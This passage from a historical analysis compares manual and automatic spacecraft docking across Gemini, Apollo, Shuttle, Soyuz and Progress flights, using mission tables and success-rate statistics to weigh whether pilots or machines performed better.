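| Gemini 6-A | Yes | 130 | 81 | 1.60 |
| Gemini 8 | Yes | 160 | 79 | 2.02 |
| Gemini 9-A, first | Yes | 113 | 68 | 1.66 |
| Gemini 9-A, second | No, by design | 61 | 20 | 3.05 |
| Gemini 9-A, third | Yes | 137 | 39 | 3.51 |
| Gemini 10, first | Yes | 360 | 84 | 4.28 |
| Gemini 10, second | No, by design | 180 | 73 | 2.46 |
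| Gemini 11, first | Until the last correction | 290 | 191 | 1.52 |
| Gemini 11, second | No, by design | 87 | 31 | 2.81 |
| Gemini 12 | No, it failed | 112 | 55 | 2.04 |

The crews used 1,630 pounds of propellant in total, about 2.3 times the minimum of 721. Evans and Czarnik attribute the wide variation to how critical the task was. Small errors in velocity could compound, leading to heavy propellant use or a failed rendezvous. Braking was especially delicate because a pilot who slowed too early had to spend longer correcting sideways drift.

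These ratios put an upper limit on how much extra propellant hand flying used. The minimum assumes a perfect approach, which no automatic system would have achieved either, and some of the excess came from guidance errors that the pilot had to correct. To measure the pilot's share of the excess, NASA would have needed automatic Gemini flights for comparison, and it never made any.

In the table, the four rendezvous without radar used about 2.5 times the minimum in total, compared with 2.2 times for the other six. Lovell and Aldrin did about as well with a broken radar as Armstrong and Scott did with a working one. Four cases, three of them planned exercises, are too few to show that radar made no difference, but they suggest that the missing radar was only part of McDivitt's problem on Gemini 4. Later crews flew up to a target by eye because they had a calculated path to follow and knew when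 to fire.

### Apollo and the latches that would not catch

A landing on the Moon required two dockings. On the way out, the command module pilot turned the ship round, docked with the lunar module and pulled it free of the rocket. After the landing, the upper part of the lunar module climbed back into lunar orbit and rejoined the command module, the only craft that could bring the crew home. Engineers wrote complex procedures for either craft to rescue a rendezvous that had gone wrong, and refined them throughout the programme. Goodman records that no crew had to use them.

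Crews on Apollo 9 through Apollo 17 docked 17 times, twice on every mission except Apollo 13, which had one docking. Three crews who flew to the Skylab space station and the crew who met a Soviet Soyuz in 1975 then used the same basic mechanism. Wikipedia's *Apollo Docking Mechanism* lists serious problems on only two of these thirteen missions, Apollo 14 and the first crewed flight to Skylab, and both times the probe failed to catch.

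The Apollo probe had three small latches at its tip, which were supposed to snap into a socket at the bottom of a cone on the other craft. The probe would then retract and pull the two craft together until twelve larger latches closed around the tunnel. On 31 January 1971, a few hours after the launch of Apollo 14, Stuart Roosa flew the probe into the cone, but the small latches did not hold. He tried four more times, coming in faster and on one attempt thrusting for six seconds after contact, but the craft still drifted apart.

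Houston then suggested bypassing the small latches. Roosa would push forward with his thrusters to hold the craft together while the crew retracted the probe, in the hope that some of the large latches would catch by themselves. Nothing happened for several seconds. Astronomy's *Apollo 14* recounts that the latches then engaged in a series of loud snaps.

The crew brought the probe home for investigators to examine. Langley reports in *The Apollo 14 Docking Anomaly* that Roosa's flying stayed within the design limits on every attempt. The mechanism could accept closing speeds from 0.03 to 0.305 m/s and a first contact up to 30 centimetres off centre. On each failed contact, the probe stayed in the socket for at least 1.4 seconds, while the latches needed at most 0.08 seconds to respond. Scratches on the cone showed that the latches had never locked, because locked latches would have left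 paired marks.

Investigators could not determine whether a piece of debris had blocked the mechanism and later fallen out, or an internal cam had jammed. A probe intended for Apollo 16 had failed in much the same way during ground tests, and the Apollo 14 probe jammed once in 60 cycles when engineers laid it on its side. NASA tightened its cleanliness rules and changed the design to stop the cam from jamming.

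Apollo 14 supports human control because the pilot flew accurately and the crew and Houston found a new way to use a broken mechanism. But an automatic ship might also have docked. Controllers could have sent it the same commands by radio if its designers had let them fire the thrusters and retract the probe at the same time.

The first Skylab crew had similar trouble in May 1973. After repeated attempts, they put on their spacesuits, emptied the cabin of air and rewired the probe so they could retract it without the small latches. They then docked much as Roosa had.

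The same crew also found that a pilot's corrections could set off a reaction in the target. They had flown close to Skylab so that one of them, standing in the open hatch, could reach a jammed solar panel with a tool. Goodman writes that when the pilot fired the thrusters to stop the ship from drifting closer, Skylab's thrusters fired automatically to hold the station's attitude, and the two craft moved apart. Film of Apollo's exhaust striking a sunshade on Skylab later worried Soviet engineers preparing for the joint flight. For the Apollo-Soyuz docking in July 1975, planners arranged for four of Apollo's thrusters to be disabled within two seconds of contact to protect the solar panels on Soyuz.

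### The Shuttle's dockings

Gemini and Apollo pilots looked along the docking axis as they closed in, but Shuttle pilots worked from controls at the back of the flight deck and depended on cameras. They took manual control about 600 metres out, after the last computed correction. The radar measured range down to 30 metres, and a laser in the payload bay worked from 1.5 kilometres to 1.5 metres. The crew checked both with a hand-held laser. Over the last 90 metres, they used a camera at the centre of the docking mechanism to line up the ship, according to Polites.

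The Shuttle first approached the space station Mir in February 1995 without docking. It then docked there nine times, starting with STS-71, under a programme agreed between NASA and Russia. Between December 1998 and July 2011 it made 37 flights to the International Space Station. On the first, STS-88, the crew used the robot arm to join the station's first two modules, and on the later flights the crews docked with the station.

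Every Shuttle crew that set out to dock with a station succeeded. From Gemini 8 onward, every earlier crew that reached a usable docking port also docked, although two had to work around a faulty probe.

Shuttle crews had more difficulty with satellites, many of which were not designed for retrieval in orbit. Crews could not always test their capture equipment on the real satellite before launch, and on several missions the equipment did not fit or did not work. Goodman and Brazzel blame poor knowledge of the targets and the lack of joint tests. The crews recovered by using the robot arm differently or by grabbing the satellite with their gloved hands. These were captures, not dockings, but an automatic system of the time could not have done what the crews did.

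### The cost of preparing each crew

The Shuttle's perfect rendezvous record took "considerable" planning and training, according to Dougherty and Meyer (1991) in *The Real-time Operations of the Space Shuttle Orbiter during Rendezvous*. Both flight crews and ground staff needed the training because a rendezvous required different knowledge from launch or landing. NASA also kept a specialised group of controllers for these flights and maintained separate ship and ground software that had little in common. Dougherty and Meyer thought NASA could save on training by making one pilot a specialist in orbital flying and sending experienced rendezvous crews up again.

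Polites was more critical in 1998. He called the American approach "very labor-intensive and expensive" because it needed extensive crew training and duplicate systems to ensure success. He also criticised the planning. NASA had fitted each rendezvous to its mission and had not tried to standardise them, while the Russians reused the same automatic procedure.

Neither paper gives a figure in dollars or hours, and both were part of efforts to bring automatic docking to NASA. Polites was arguing for a development programme. But Goodman and Brazzel agreed that the manual methods were labour-intensive, even though they saw real advantages in them.

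It is harder to say how much of that cost came from flying by hand. The Shuttle visited two space stations and many satellites, each with its own shape, attitude and sensitivity to thruster exhaust. Engineers would have had to study those differences for an automatic ship too, then write and test software to handle them. A pilot who flew the same route to the same port every time would have needed much less preparation than Shuttle crews.

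## What did Soviet automatic docking achieve, and how automatic was it?

Soviet engineers built the standard, repeatable approach that NASA never adopted. From January 1978, uncrewed Progress cargo ships docked automatically with Soviet space stations. The crewed Soyuz had automatic equipment too, but on most of its early flights to the stations a cosmonaut took the controls for the last 100 metres or so, so only the uncrewed flights show what the equipment could do by itself.

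### How Igla found and followed its target

In 1962 Korolev's design bureau asked the radio institute NII-648, now called RIPI, to study equipment that could bring two spacecraft together. According to the institute, the accuracy and weight the bureau wanted "seemed impossible". Yevgeny Kandaurov, who led the project, had worked on missile homing for many years, according to the news site Scientific Russia. Nikolai Pilyugin, a leading designer of guidance systems, told the engineers that nothing good would come of the project.

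The Soviet system was called Igla, Russian for "needle". The active ship, which did most of the manoeuvring, carried an interrogator that sent out radio signals, and the passive ship carried a transponder that answered them. The active ship needed separate antennas for searching, tracking and docking. Differences in signal strength between antennas showed where the target was. When Korolev saw a poster of Soyuz with all its antennas, he complained that his engineers had made him an "antenna carrier" instead of a crewed ship.

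Hinman and Bushman describe the flight path as a constant-bearing approach, in which the other craft stays in the same direction while the distance to it shrinks, so that the two meet. To dock this way, the ship had to cancel any sideways drift and brake in time.

Igla worked only while the two docking ports faced each other, so the passive craft had to keep turning towards the active one. This took a lot of fuel when the passive craft was a large station. Brody (1990), in the internet newsgroup post *Soviet Docking (3 of 4)*, says that docking a Progress with Mir typically used about 192 kilograms of fuel. In November 1987 controllers tried a new way of turning the station, which cut this to about 82 kilograms.

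### What Kurs changed

Kurs, Russian for "course", first flew in May 1986 on Soyuz TM-1, an uncrewed test ship. With Kurs, Mir could hold its attitude while the arriving ship flew round to the correct port, so the much heavier station no longer had to turn. Hinman and Bushman point out that the ship could burn more fuel this way.

According to the Gagarin Cosmonaut Training Center's *Soyuz Crew Operations Manual* (1999), Mir carried its own Kurs equipment, which exchanged signals with the ship. Brody writes that Kurs needed no transponder on the target, but the manual is the better source because the centre trained the crews who used the system. The manual describes the approach as follows.

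1. The ship's computer tests two sets of Kurs electronics and selects the better one.
2. Ship and station transmit and listen in all directions, for up to a minute, until the ship receives a steady signal. Kurs can do this from at least 300 kilometres away.
3. The ship turns until it points within 5° of the station. Kurs then measures the distance, the closing speed and the rate at which the line of sight is turning, and the computer calculates the burns.
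4. At 10 kilometres, Kurs stops measuring, tests itself for up to 100 seconds, and finds the station again.
5. Within 1 kilometre, the ship uses signals from the station to fly round to the chosen port.
6. At 150 metres, the ship stops and holds its position within range of ground stations. Once it has lined up with the port, the crew keys in a command called "GO for Berthing", and the ship moves in.

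Kurs steered the ship, but the ship did not close the final gap until a crew member approved. The manual describes Kurs after 13 years of use, so the earliest flights may have worked differently. From February 1990, each Soyuz also had a domed window so that the crew could watch the station and fly the approach by hand if Kurs failed.

### Kosmos 186 and Kosmos 188

The first attempts to fly Soyuz went badly. In November 1966 the first test ship, Kosmos 133, had such trouble controlling its attitude that controllers cancelled the launch of its docking partner. The next rocket exploded on the launch pad, and a third ship returned with a hole burned through its heat shield. Soyuz 1, launched in April 1967 with Vladimir Komarov aboard, was also due to dock, but faults appeared soon after launch and the second ship stayed on the ground. Komarov died when the parachutes of Soyuz 1 failed.

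For the next, uncrewed pair, Mishin's team planned only an approach to within 50 to 70 metres. According to Drew Ex Machina, Mishin and others doubted that Igla could make the final corrections without a cosmonaut.

Kosmos 186, the active ship, launched on 27 October 1967. Three days later a second rocket put Kosmos 188 into orbit 24 kilometres from it. The ships were so close, and working so well, that the controllers decided to try a docking after all. A ground station in the Soviet Far East sent the command to begin before both ships passed out of radio range over the Pacific.

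RussianSpaceWeb's *Soyuz spacecraft dock in space* reconstructs the rendezvous, which took 54 minutes. The ships spent 127 seconds turning to face each other while they drifted apart at 90 kilometres per hour (25 m/s). Kosmos 186 used its main engine to reverse the drift and begin the approach. In all, it made more than 30 turns and fired that engine 28 times. At 350 metres it switched automatically to a slower mode and finished with 17 firings of its small thrusters.

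The controllers first learned of the docking from fragments of shortwave transmissions and waited for the ships to come back into range before celebrating. NASA's *50 Years Ago* puts the docking at 62 minutes after the launch of Kosmos 188. The fastest Gemini crew had taken 94 minutes.

Engineers then looked at the recorded data and found that the approach had been rough. RussianSpaceWeb's *Aftermath of the Soyuz docking mission* lists four faults that they reported that November:

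- The main engine failed three times to respond to the first command to fire.
- Kosmos 186 made unnecessary turns when it was one or two kilometres from its target.
- Igla's signals fluctuated.
- Igla's range finder kept switching between scales.

Both ships had also used far more propellant than planned.

The docking was incomplete. The probe caught in the cone, but the two ports stayed about 85 millimetres apart, too far for the electrical connectors to meet. The engineers disagreed about the cause. One told the November meeting that the ports had been at very different temperatures and no longer fitted together. Vladimir Syromyatnikov, an expert on docking mechanisms, later blamed a sheet of protective plastic. Before launch, technicians had accidentally retracted the probe while the plastic still covered it, and the mechanism had pulled the plastic in. One specialist suggested another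 test, but his colleagues told him not to worry, since nobody expected a docking on this flight. In a third account, the ships were sliding sideways when they met, and the impact bent the probe.

Igla was at fault if the ships met with too much sideways speed, but not if heat or plastic made the docking mechanism fail. Chertok (2011), in *Rockets and People*, blames careless assembly, which supports Syromyatnikov's account. But RussianSpaceWeb reports that the ships met at the very edge of the permitted limits, so a poor approach may still have been the cause.

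After three and a half hours the ships separated, and both had trouble on the way home. Kosmos 186 lost the use of a sensor and came down on a steeper, harsher path than planned, but its parachute worked and it landed softly on 31 October. Two days later, the attitude system on Kosmos 188 let the engine fire while the ship was pointing too far from the correct direction. The ship came in at too shallow an angle, and a self-destruct system meant to keep Soviet craft from landing abroad blew it up over Irkutsk. Engineers later calculated that it would have landed about 400 kilometres past its target, still inside the Soviet Union. NASA calls the explosion accidental. In Drew Ex Machina's account, the system worked as designed, but its designers had not allowed for a harmless overshoot.

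The Soviet press celebrated the docking with drawings of invented spacecraft, and no official publication admitted that the two ships were Soyuz until 1985. RIPI still writes that the docking took place "without control from the Earth" and "On the first attempt!" Apart from the command that started the approach, both statements are fair, but RIPI doesn't mention the gap between the ports. Chertok, who helped run the flight, was franker. The engineers had dedicated the docking to the 50th anniversary of the October Revolution, and he calls it "not a full-fledged gift". The docking did prove that two spacecraft could find each other and make contact while nobody on Earth could see or correct them.

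### Kosmos 212 and Kosmos 213

Chertok's team repeated the experiment in April 1968. Kosmos 212, the active ship, flew well on its first day. About two hours before the launch of Kosmos 213, analysts noticed that Kosmos 212's roll thrusters had twice worked at a tenth of their proper strength. They suspected the unit that would command the thrusters during the approach, and one of them asked for a 24-hour delay. By then the second rocket was full of liquid oxygen. Mishin gave the control team ten minutes to approve or forbid the launch. All but three members of the review team voted to go ahead.

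Kosmos 213 reached orbit only 4 kilometres from Kosmos 212. Twenty minutes after launch, as the ships left radio range, they were 335 metres apart and closing at 2 m/s, less than three minutes from contact at that speed. They docked while out of radio range, within an hour of the second launch. This time the ports closed fully, the electrical connectors joined, and the ships stayed together for 3 hours 50 minutes.

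Later, Kosmos 212 failed to fire its main engine for a test. The ship's attitude system had a spare circuit and a device to check the main circuit and switch to the spare if necessary. That device had failed, and it stopped a healthy system from working. Chertok called this a conceptual error, because the designers had overlooked that the device could fail.

He proposed to replace "the future cosmonaut with commands from the ground". Controllers checked which way the ship was pointing by watching the horizon through its television camera, as a cosmonaut would have done through a window. Both ships landed safely. The docking had needed no human help, but the return of Kosmos 212 depended on people who could see that the automatic equipment was wrong.

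On the flight back to Moscow, Chertok argued with the cosmonaut Alexei Leonov about who should control a spacecraft. The cosmonauts said the dockings would have been more reliable with a person on each ship. Chertok answered that no pilot could have saved Soyuz 1. His reply was a reason to fly uncrewed tests, since engineers should find such faults before anyone flies, but it didn't address whether pilots would make docking more reliable. Two flights were too few to settle that question.

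### Beregovoi and Shatalov

Georgii Beregovoi, a wartime pilot and test pilot, had met the designers that April and told them they were too cautious. He thought they should put cosmonauts on new ships sooner instead of spending years on uncrewed launches. In October 1968 he flew Soyuz 3, with orders to dock with the uncrewed Soyuz 2.

Igla brought him to within 200 metres of Soyuz 2, where he took manual control while out of contact with the ground. At 40 to 50 metres, he tried to line up the ships, but Soyuz 2 kept turning the opposite way from what he expected. According to Drew Ex Machina, he was approaching upside down. Igla was still turning Soyuz 2 in response to his ship's movements, and because the two craft were rolled 180° apart, his corrections made the misalignment worse. He flew past, tried again, and gave up after using 80 kilograms of propellant, which left him at most 10 kilograms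 for the rest of the flight.

The engineers blamed the failed docking on pilot error. According to Gerovitch, Kamanin pointed out that the controls differed from the simulator's and that Beregovoi had had too little time to get used to weightlessness. Beregovoi also complained that the slightest touch on the hand controllers set the ship moving, which was "good for an automaton" but a strain for a person. These are good excuses, but Igla had twice flown the last 200 metres to contact, and an experienced test pilot had just failed to do so. The arrangement also made his mistake harder to recognise, because he was steering one ship by hand while the other reacted to him automatically.

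For the next flight, Mishin's minister wanted him to use the automatic system, which had docked twice, once incompletely. Mishin insisted on a pilot instead, and this time the pilot was thoroughly prepared. Vladimir Shatalov flew about 800 simulated dockings before he took off in Soyuz 4 in January 1969. According to Brody (1990), in *Soviet docking (2 of 4)*, Shatalov flew by hand to within a few kilometres of Soyuz 5, let the automatic system close the distance to 100 metres, and then took over again and docked. Two of the Soyuz 5 crew put on spacesuits and crossed to his ship.

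This was the first docking between two crewed spacecraft. It showed that a cosmonaut could dock a Soyuz by hand after 800 rehearsals, but not how well the next cosmonaut would do after fewer. The programme later reduced the required number of rehearsals to 150.

### Automatic approach, manual docking

Soyuz crews kept roughly this division of labour when they began flying to the Salyut stations in 1971. The table lists flights on which a crew took over from the automatic system at a known distance. The figures come from Brody's posts, including Brody (1990), in *Soviet docking (4 of 4)*, and from Drew Ex Machina.

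| Flight | Target | Crew took over at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soyuz 3 (1968) | Soyuz 2 | 200 m | No docking |
| Soyuz 4 (1969) | Soyuz 5 | 100 m | Docked |
| Soyuz 10 (1971) | Salyut 1 | 180 m | Docked, but the crew could not board |
| Soyuz 11 (1971) | Salyut 1 | 100 m | Docked |
| Soyuz 14 (1974) | Salyut 3 | about 100 m | Docked |
| Soyuz 17 (1975) | Salyut 4 | about 100 m | Docked |
| Soyuz 18B (1975) | Salyut 4 | about 100 m | Docked |
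| Soyuz 24 (1977) | Salyut 5 | 80 m | Docked |
| Soyuz 25 (1977) | Salyut 6 | 120 m | No usable docking |
| Soyuz T-2 (1980) | Salyut 6 | 180 m | Docked |

The pilots had little time. Igla brought Soyuz 11 from 6 kilometres to 100 metres and handed it to Georgi Dobrovolsky at 0.9 m/s, nine times the speed that NASA's 0.1% rule would have allowed. Unless he braked, he had under two minutes before contact. He had slowed to 0.3 m/s by the time he was 60 metres away, and he docked without trouble. (He and his crew died on the way home, when a valve opened and let the air out of their cabin.)

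Two later crews never got close enough for a pilot to take over. One was the crew of Soyuz 23, whose automatic system malfunctioned more than 100 metres from Salyut 5 in October 1976. They had trained to take over only from 100 metres or closer, so they had to give up and land.

In April 1979 the main engine of Soyuz 33 failed on the way to Salyut 6. Ground controllers called off the docking, and the crew used the backup engine to return to Earth on a steep re-entry. Neither automatic guidance nor a pilot can complete a rendezvous without a working engine, so this failure was not evidence against either.

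### Progress and the abort rule

An uncrewed Soyuz tested the automatic docking system at Salyut 4 in late 1975. Brody identifies the ship as Soyuz 20, while Hinman and Bushman name Kosmos 772. Progress 1 followed, flying to Salyut 6 in January 1978. It carried twice as much rendezvous and docking equipment as the crewed Soyuz, and a second outside camera gave controllers a stereo view. Its approach took two days, while a crewed ship usually took one.

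People still watched closely. Progress 1 sent its data to both the ground and Salyut 6, so that people in either place could help. The station's crew were on the loop, sitting at their own controls and ready to move Salyut out of the way.

To decide whether to call off a docking, the ship's computer checked about 100 parameters every second. If the main radar failed, the computer switched to the spare and carried on. But if any parameter went out of range, the ship broke off the approach and withdrew to about 100 kilometres. Controllers could then study the problem and try again about two days later.

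The rule let a machine with limited judgement be cautious, because a false alarm wasted only two days and some propellant, while an undetected fault could mean losing a station. It worked as intended in June 1990, when the Kristall module's computer found a fault in one of the attitude thrusters during the approach to Mir and stopped the docking. Ground controllers completed the docking later with a backup set of thrusters.

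The Kvant module came much closer to disaster in April 1987. It was 200 metres from Mir when Igla lost the station's signal. Kvant's thrusters did not slow it down, and it passed about 10 metres from Mir. The cosmonauts were waiting in their Soyuz in spacesuits in case of a collision. Controllers spent several days on the problem while Kvant drifted 400 kilometres away, then brought it back and made contact on the second attempt. An automatic abort protects a station only if the ship can still move out of the way, and Kvant missed Mir partly by luck.

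Kvant was a station module, not a cargo ship. According to Brody, no Progress had any docking problem up to May 1988. Soviet secrecy is a reason for some caution about this record, but an outright failure would have been hard to hide because the crews needed the supplies.

### Clark's tallies

Brody also quotes two success rates that the historian Phillip Clark calculated in 1988. Half of ten crewed launches to the stations before Salyut 6 succeeded, as did 94% of the flights to Salyut 6. Clark's second figure combines flights with and without crews, which the table separates.

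| Flights | Launched | Succeeded | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed, to Salyut 1, 3, 4 and 5 | 10 | 5 | Soyuz 10, 11, 15, 18-1 and 23 |
| Crewed, to Salyut 6 | 18 | 16 | Soyuz 25 and 33 |
| Uncrewed, to Salyut 6 | 15 | 15 | None |

The 15 uncrewed flights were 12 Progress ships, a larger craft called Kosmos 1267, and two Soyuz ships (Soyuz T-1 and Soyuz 34).

These figures measure the success of whole missions, not just docking. In the first group, Soyuz 18-1 never reached orbit, and Soyuz 11 docked successfully before its crew died on the return. Soyuz 10 also docked, although its crew could not get into the station. Of the nine ships that reached orbit, seven (78%) docked, and Soyuz 15 and 23 did not.

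The second figure is often read as a success for automation, but the Progress flights did little to raise it. Crewed flights alone improved from 50% to 89%. Nor do the 15 uncrewed successes prove that ships without crews were more reliable. If two failures fell at random among 33 flights, the chance that both would fall on the 18 crewed ones is

(18/33) × (17/32) ≈ 0.29.

Even if flights with and without crews were equally reliable, a difference this large would appear by chance nearly three times in ten. Also, one of the two failures came from a broken engine. The case for Progress is stronger because the spacecraft kept docking successfully for years after Clark's count for Salyut 6 ended in 1981.

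### Why cargo ships did better

In the abstract of *Soviet automated rendezvous and docking system overview*, a paper written for NASA in the early 1990s, Hinman and Bushman call automatic docking "a reliable mode of resupply and reboost". For crewed ships, however, they found that it had "not been overly successful". Designers intended the Soyuz T, which carried crews from 1980, to dock entirely by itself, but its crews routinely overrode the automatic system and docked by hand. Hinman and Bushman list overloaded computers, lost radar signals and failed antennas among the reasons given.

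The first Progress ships carried twice as much equipment, which may explain some of the difference. Cargo ships also had more time. The 1999 Soyuz manual gives a crewed ship 4.2 days of independent flight, with 2.2 to reach the station and dock, and 2 for the return and a reserve. A two-day wait for a second attempt would use up all of that reserve. A cargo ship had time to back off, but a crew that saw a suspicious reading and could steer by hand had good reason to dock at once.

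Crewed ships could dock automatically, as Soyuz 38 did in September 1980. Soyuz T-3 did the same two months later, with its computer controlling the approach from 5 kilometres. On other flights the crew took over, but this doesn't always show that the automatic system had failed. Clark counts Soyuz T-2, in June 1980, as a failure of the automatic system at 180 metres. But Alexei Yeliseyev, a former cosmonaut, explained that the computer had selected an approach that neither the crew nor the controllers had practised, so the crew took over to be ready for an emergency. The crew believed that the automatic system would have docked successfully if left alone.

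## Do the two records show which method was safer?

American crews almost always docked when they had something to dock with, while early Soviet ships, with their automatic equipment, often did not. A simple argument from these records is that pilots did better, so people should keep direct control of irreversible AI actions.

Both observations are true, but cosmonauts were steering several of the Soviet ships that failed, so comparing the two countries is not the same as comparing pilots with machines.

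### Sorting the flights by who was steering

The table lists the Gemini and Soyuz flights that set out to dock between 1965 and October 1977, plus Soyuz 33, which an engine failure stopped in 1979. Most of the Soviet entries come from Brody and Chertok. The table omits the joint flight with Apollo. It also omits Soyuz 21, which docked in 1976, because Brody does not say who steered it. "Joined loosely" means the two craft held together but could not complete the connection.

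| Flight | Who flew the last stretch | Outcome | Cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 6 and 9 (1965–66) | Nobody | No docking | Target lost at launch |
| Gemini 9-A (1966) | Pilot | No docking | Target's port blocked |
| Gemini 8, 10, 11 and 12 (1966) | Pilot | Docked | |
| Kosmos 133 and Soyuz 1 (1966–67) | Nobody | No docking | Faults in the ship; target never launched |
| Kosmos 186 and 188 (1967) | Automatic | Joined loosely | Disputed: steering or docking mechanism |
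| Kosmos 212 and 213 (1968) | Automatic | Docked | |
| Soyuz 3 (1968) | Pilot | No docking | Steering |
| Soyuz 4 (1969) | Pilot | Docked | |
| Soyuz 8 (1969) | Pilot, after Igla failed | No docking | Sensor, then authority |
| Soyuz 10 (1971) | Pilot | Joined loosely | Docking mechanism |
| Soyuz 11 (1971) | Pilot | Docked | |
| Soyuz 14 (1974) | Pilot (Brody) or automatic (Chertok) | Docked | |
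| Soyuz 15 (1974) | Automatic | No docking | Sensor |
| Soyuz 17, 18B and 24 (1975–77) | Pilot | Docked | |
| Soyuz 18-1 (1975) | Nobody | No docking | Launch rocket |
| Uncrewed Soyuz to Salyut 4 (1975) | Automatic | Docked | |
| Soyuz 23 (1976) | Automatic | No docking | Sensor |
| Soyuz 25 (1977) | Pilot | No usable docking | Disputed: steering or docking mechanism |
| Soyuz 33 (1979) | Nobody | No docking | Engine |

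"Authority" means that the crew lacked permission to act. Gerovitch reports that the Soyuz 8 crew asked to steer by hand when they were about 1,000 metres from Soyuz 7, and that the ships drifted to about 3,000 metres apart while the crew waited for an answer.

Neither a pilot nor a machine could have docked on seven of these flights: Gemini 6, 9 and 9-A, Kosmos 133, and Soyuz 1, 18-1 and 33. The answer from the other 19 depends on how one sorts them. The figures below follow Brody on Soyuz 14 and count a loose join as a failure.

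| Sorted by | Group | Docked |
|---|---|---|
| Country | American | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| | Soviet | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Who flew the last stretch | Pilot | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| | Automatic system | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Whether the Soviet ships carried a crew | Crew aboard | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| | No crew | 2 of 3 (67%) |

The gap is 47 percentage points between the countries but only 31 between pilots and machines. Among Soviet ships, those without a crew did slightly better, though three flights are far too few to rely on.

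Sorting docking attempts by who flew the last stretch is biased against the automatic system. If Igla did its part of a crewed approach well and the pilot finished it, the docking counts as the pilot's success. If Igla failed too early for the pilot to take over, as on Soyuz 15 and 23, the failure counts against automation. On Soyuz 8, however, the pilot took over from a broken system, and the failure counts against him. Sorting by whether a crew was aboard avoids this problem, but it tests pilot and machine together rather than either one alone.

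The causes of the failures look worse for automatic docking than for manual docking. Igla's measurements went wrong in three of the seven Soviet failures, while a pilot's steering was clearly at fault in only one, Soyuz 3.

Some of these causes are less certain than the table suggests. *Soyuz*, a chapter of the reference work *Mir Hardware Heritage*, reports that a "weak" docking unit was blamed for Soyuz 10. Chertok attributes the failure of Soyuz 25 to the crew misreading a view of the station that they had never seen in their simulator, while Brody attributes it to a faulty docking fixture. Officials could also have reasons to prefer one cause to another. After Igla measured the distance incorrectly on Soyuz 15, the Americans, who were due to dock with a Soyuz the next year, asked for an explanation. According to Gerovitch, the Soviet side blamed the cosmonauts for not switching the system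 off, although the system had obviously failed.

### How much a run of successes can prove

Suppose that a method succeeds with probability p on every flight, and that one flight's result does not affect another's. The chance of n successes in a row is then pⁿ. The lowest p that would still give such a run a 5% chance is

p = 0.05^(1/n).

Statisticians call this a one-sided 95% lower bound. If it were calculated for many records, it would be above the true success rate at most 5% of the time.

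| Flights | Successes | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| First two uncrewed Soviet pairs | 2 of 2 | 22% |
| Gemini missions with a usable target | 4 of 4 | 47% |
| Progress to Salyut 6 | 12 of 12 | 78% |
| Progress to Salyut 6 and Salyut 7 | 25 of 25 | 89% |
| Shuttle to Mir and the International Space Station | 45 of 45 | 94% |

A docking method that fails half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of succeeding four times in a row, so Gemini's method could still be that unreliable despite its perfect record. The two Soviet pairs are even weaker evidence. The table counts the loose join of Kosmos 186 and 188 as a success. If it was a failure, the Soviet record is one out of two, and the lower bound on the success rate falls from 22% to 2.5%.

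The fourth row includes 13 Progress flights to Salyut 7, the number in a note by Chertok's editor. Chertok gives ten, which would lower the bound to 87%. Neither Progress nor the Shuttle had a failure, and the Shuttle's bound is higher only because it flew more often, so these figures are not evidence that pilots did better.

The formula also assumes that flights are independent, but flights of the same design are not. The 12 Progress ships carried the same kind of equipment to the same station, so a flaw that appeared only in unusual conditions could have stayed hidden on all of them, then caused several failures once those conditions arose. The equipment also varied from one set to the next. On Soyuz 23, one of Igla's measurements fluctuated, and the ship kept firing its thrusters in response. Investigators never found the source, but they found that most Igla sets had the fault only weakly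 or not at all, and they proposed factory measurements to screen out suspect sets.

In an extreme case, if the 12 Progress ships came from three production batches and all the ships in a batch succeeded or failed together, the 12 flights would amount to three trials, and the bound would drop from 78% to 37%. Gemini has the same weakness, because its crews shared planners, simulators and a type of target.

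These figures measure how often ships docked, not how safe they were. A ship that backs away from a station has failed to dock, but everyone is safe. Soyuz 15 and Soyuz 23 both count as failures, but only Soyuz 15 passed 40 metres from its station at 20 m/s. No crew died in a docking under either method, but there were too few flights for that to show much about the risk. By the same formula, the risk of death per attempt could be as high as 19% for the 14 attempts that a pilot finished and 45% for the five automatic ones.

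### What else differed

Several other differences made American pilots look better than their skill alone would explain. Gemini's crews had a radar and a computer. According to *The Partnership*, NASA's history of the Apollo-Soyuz flight, when a component failed, American crews switched to another and tried to continue, while cosmonauts landed as soon as possible. *The Partnership* also describes Soyuz as built mainly for automatic control from the ground, with simpler guidance equipment than Apollo's. Once Igla had failed, the crew of Soyuz 8 had nothing aboard to measure their distance and closing speed.

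Soviet pilots sometimes had poor preparation and difficult targets, which makes manual control look worse than it was. Georgii Beregovoi had to dock Soyuz 3 in the dark, soon after reaching orbit for the first time, and he felt sick for 10 to 12 hours. His simulator had not shown the antenna that would have revealed he was upside down. His target also turned in response to his ship, while Gemini's Agena held steady. Chertok, who helped plan the flight, wrote that its designers made a person "the decisive yet least reliable link in the control loop".

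Soviet crews also had less time for a second attempt. After the deaths of the Soyuz 11 crew, engineers redesigned Soyuz and replaced its solar panels with batteries. According to *Soyuz*, the new version could fly independently for only two days. This limit lowers the Soviet success rate but isn't evidence of who steered better.

Gaps in radio coverage also hurt the Soviet record. A crew who needed permission to steer could lose their chance to dock while they waited, whereas an automatic ship could carry on without permission, though nobody on the ground could help if it went wrong. The two uncrewed pairs docked while out of radio contact, which makes their success more impressive than if they had been supervised.

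Other differences make automatic docking look better than it should. By the time Progress first flew, engineers had spent ten years correcting Igla's faults. Part of Progress's advantage over the early crewed ships therefore comes from the general improvement in Soviet spaceflight, not from automation. The record of crewed flights also improved over those years.

Secrecy probably helped the reputation of automatic flights more than that of pilots, because an uncrewed failure was easier to hide. When a new space station ran out of propellant within hours of launch in 1973, the official news agency announced it as Kosmos 557, another satellite in a long numbered series. *Soyuz* does not establish whether Kosmos 238, in 1968, was only a test flight or a target for a crewed ship that never launched. The Soviet press also misreported crewed flights, celebrating Soyuz 3 as a triumph.

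The definition of success affects the automatic group most, because the group is so small. *Cosmos 186*, an online reference entry, attributes the loose join of the first Soviet pair to misalignment and reports that the ships met only on the second attempt. If loose joins count as dockings, and Chertok is right that Soyuz 14 docked automatically, pilots succeeded on 10 of 13 attempts (77%) and machines on 4 of 6 (67%). The gap is then 10 points instead of 31. Nobody has measured how much each of the other differences matters, so there is no way to subtract their effects from the gap.

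### Rescues and accidents that never happened

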